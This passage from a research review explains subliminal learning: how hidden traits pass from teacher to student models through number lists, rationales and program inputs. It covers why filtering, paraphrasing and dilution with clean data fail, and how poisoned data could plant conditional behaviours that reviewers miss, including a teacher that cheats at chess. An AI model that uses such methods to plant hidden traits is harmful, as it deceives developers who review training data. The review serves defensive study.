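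Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak at middle ranks to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks gave the strongest transfer. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, every kind of student they tested acquired the preference strongly, including the fully fine-tuned one. The researchers chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical run. Still, a larger dataset offers no protection, and penalties that keep the student close to its original parameters strengthened the effect.

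How often the trait appears may also depend on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. A developer who tests a student under a different prompt from the one used in training could miss the trait.

Most of this work concerns favourite animals, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* that more complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on that teacher's number lists, students did the same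 for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A third teacher tended to cheat at computer chess, and students trained on its numbers cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the original model. The French and chess results came from training students to match the teacher's probabilities. Training on text alone also transferred some of the French rule, but only with 50 times as much data.

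### What carries the trait

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that shift a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They found that a system prompt about loving cats acts much like adding such a vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar one. Undoing the student's change along this vector removed more than half of the trait. The vector also affects which numbers a model outputs, in ways specific to that model, so a different model would have trouble learning the trait from them.

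This explains why some traits fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals in one experiment, neither adding the vector nor training on the teacher's numbers made the model favour the animal. But the explanation is incomplete. Hadley and Gultepe found the teacher's vector in students of teachers steered with a vector, but not in students of teachers given a system prompt. In the letter-counting experiment, the best single vector reached 48.8%, well below the best student.

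Hadley and Gultepe instead emphasise accidental connections inside the model. They added random noise to the parameters shared by teacher and student. If the numbers carried a meaningful association, such as nines suggesting a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

It is also unclear whether the trait is passed on through the choice of numbers or their order. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. The replacements preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, a family of small open models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. In earlier tests on larger models, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect.

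### Transfer to other models

Shared starting parameters help a teacher pass hidden traits to a student but aren't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number lists from teachers related to them to varying degrees. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every control's, and the typical gain when it was.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
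|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The cross-model gains are real but mostly small, and in Pythia the largest often came after training so long that the student got worse at predicting ordinary text. With larger models, Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron. Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control's, but reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

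Transfer between different models is easier when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities or on varied text. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for text the students had written, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. These probabilities can include those for the animal's name, so the signal isn't entirely hidden. *Phantom transfer*, a variant that uses varied text by having the teacher answer ordinary instructions, works across model families. Feng and colleagues report that its supposedly clean answers contain faint traces of the preference, which human readers and other models can often identify.

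### Filtering, paraphrasing and mixing

Removing every mention of a trait is not enough, since all these experiments already did that. Statistical checks may not help either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it barely beat chance.

The effect of paraphrasing probably depends on which model does it. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier evidence that rewording a teacher's data destroys the signal that carries a trait. But *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher can pass on a trait by faithfully paraphrasing text from another source, even text that contradicts the trait. Transfer was strong for two of the five traits tested and weak or absent for the others.

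Filtering can even introduce a preference. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used lists of uniformly random numbers, with no teacher model. They estimated how each number would affect a model's favourite animal, then left selected numbers out of the training loss. This changed the animal that the trained model named. A filter not designed to change a preference is much less likely to do so, but the result shows that even random data can instil one when it is selected using a model's parameters.

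Mixing in clean data isn't a reliable fix. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe harmful examples that did little on their own but produced a hidden, conditional behaviour when clean examples were added. This happened when the harmful examples shared a feature that the clean ones lacked, so the student could link the behaviour to that feature instead of to the whole task.

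These findings point to a security risk as well as a risk of accidents. Someone who controls a model that supplies training data, or who can alter a public dataset, might plant a preference or a conditional behaviour that people reviewing the content would miss.

### Program records

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a trait can pass through model-written program inputs. The closest evidence comes from number lists, chess moves and model-written code, so the claims below about program records are inferences.

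The main question is whether the student has to produce the model's choices or only read them. Developers usually calculate the fine-tuning loss on the response alone, as van der Weijden and colleagues did. The theorem concerns a student that imitates its teacher's outputs, and the student doesn't imitate a number in the prompt.

| Task | Text the student learns to write | What the input writer chose in it |
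|---|---|---|
| Program induction, as in Case2Code | The original function | Nothing |
| Output prediction, answer only | The computed output | Nothing that the prompt doesn't already determine |
| Input prediction, with the recorded input as the answer | The input | Any choice among inputs that fit |

Case2Code's format therefore looks fairly safe. The input writer can still indirectly affect which functions are kept, because badly chosen inputs can cause the filters to drop a function, but this selects responses only very weakly. The protection disappears if a developer trains on the whole record, including the prompt, as in ordinary pretraining.

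In output prediction, the answer can repeat numbers the model wrote as inputs. For example, the function `limit`, which restricts a number to the range 0 to 100, returns 42 for 42. But a student that can follow the code already gives "42" a probability close to 1, so training on that answer barely changes the student. When a student has to continue a teacher's list of numbers, no calculation gives the next number, so the student can improve only by learning the teacher's habits.

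Input prediction most closely resembles the number experiments. Many inputs make `limit` return 100, and a student trained to reproduce the recorded input learns which inputs the input writer preferred. If a program has only one possible input for each output, there is no such preference to learn. Model-written inputs also tend to be small numbers, and van der Weijden and colleagues found stronger transfer with one-digit numbers than with three-digit ones, contrary to their expectations.

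A teacher makes many more choices in writing a CodeI/O rationale than in writing a single input. Most of the students came from different model families than the teacher, DeepSeek-V2.5, which should reduce the risk of passing on hidden traits. But traits have passed between families most easily through varied text, so there is more reason to suspect the rationales than the inputs.

Transfer also requires the input writer to have a trait that the student lacks. Shao and colleagues came close to the condition for strong transfer by using InternLM2-7B as both the input writer and a student, but an unaltered model has little to pass on to a copy of itself. The risk is greater if the input writer has a special system prompt, has had further fine-tuning or comes from an untrusted source.

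Generator scripts remove most of the model's choices. In a script that draws whole numbers from -100 to 200 for `limit`, the model chooses only the two endpoints, and Python's random number generator picks the rest. The range still affects how often each number appears, which was enough to pass on a preference in Pythia. If the random inputs are narrowed down afterwards, selecting them by code coverage is safer than having a model select them, because coverage depends on the program and not on a model's preferences.

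Using an input writer from a different family should also help, as should training on its text rather than its probabilities, but neither is guaranteed to block every hidden trait.

A developer could test this directly with fairly few resources by having one model write inputs for the same programs twice, with and without a system prompt that gives it a favourite animal, and training students on each set. Comparing the students' answers to questions about animals, separately for input prediction, output prediction and program induction, would show whether the preference had passed to them and through which task. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives a reason to ask about other preferences too, since testing only for the teacher's own trait can miss related traits the student has picked up.
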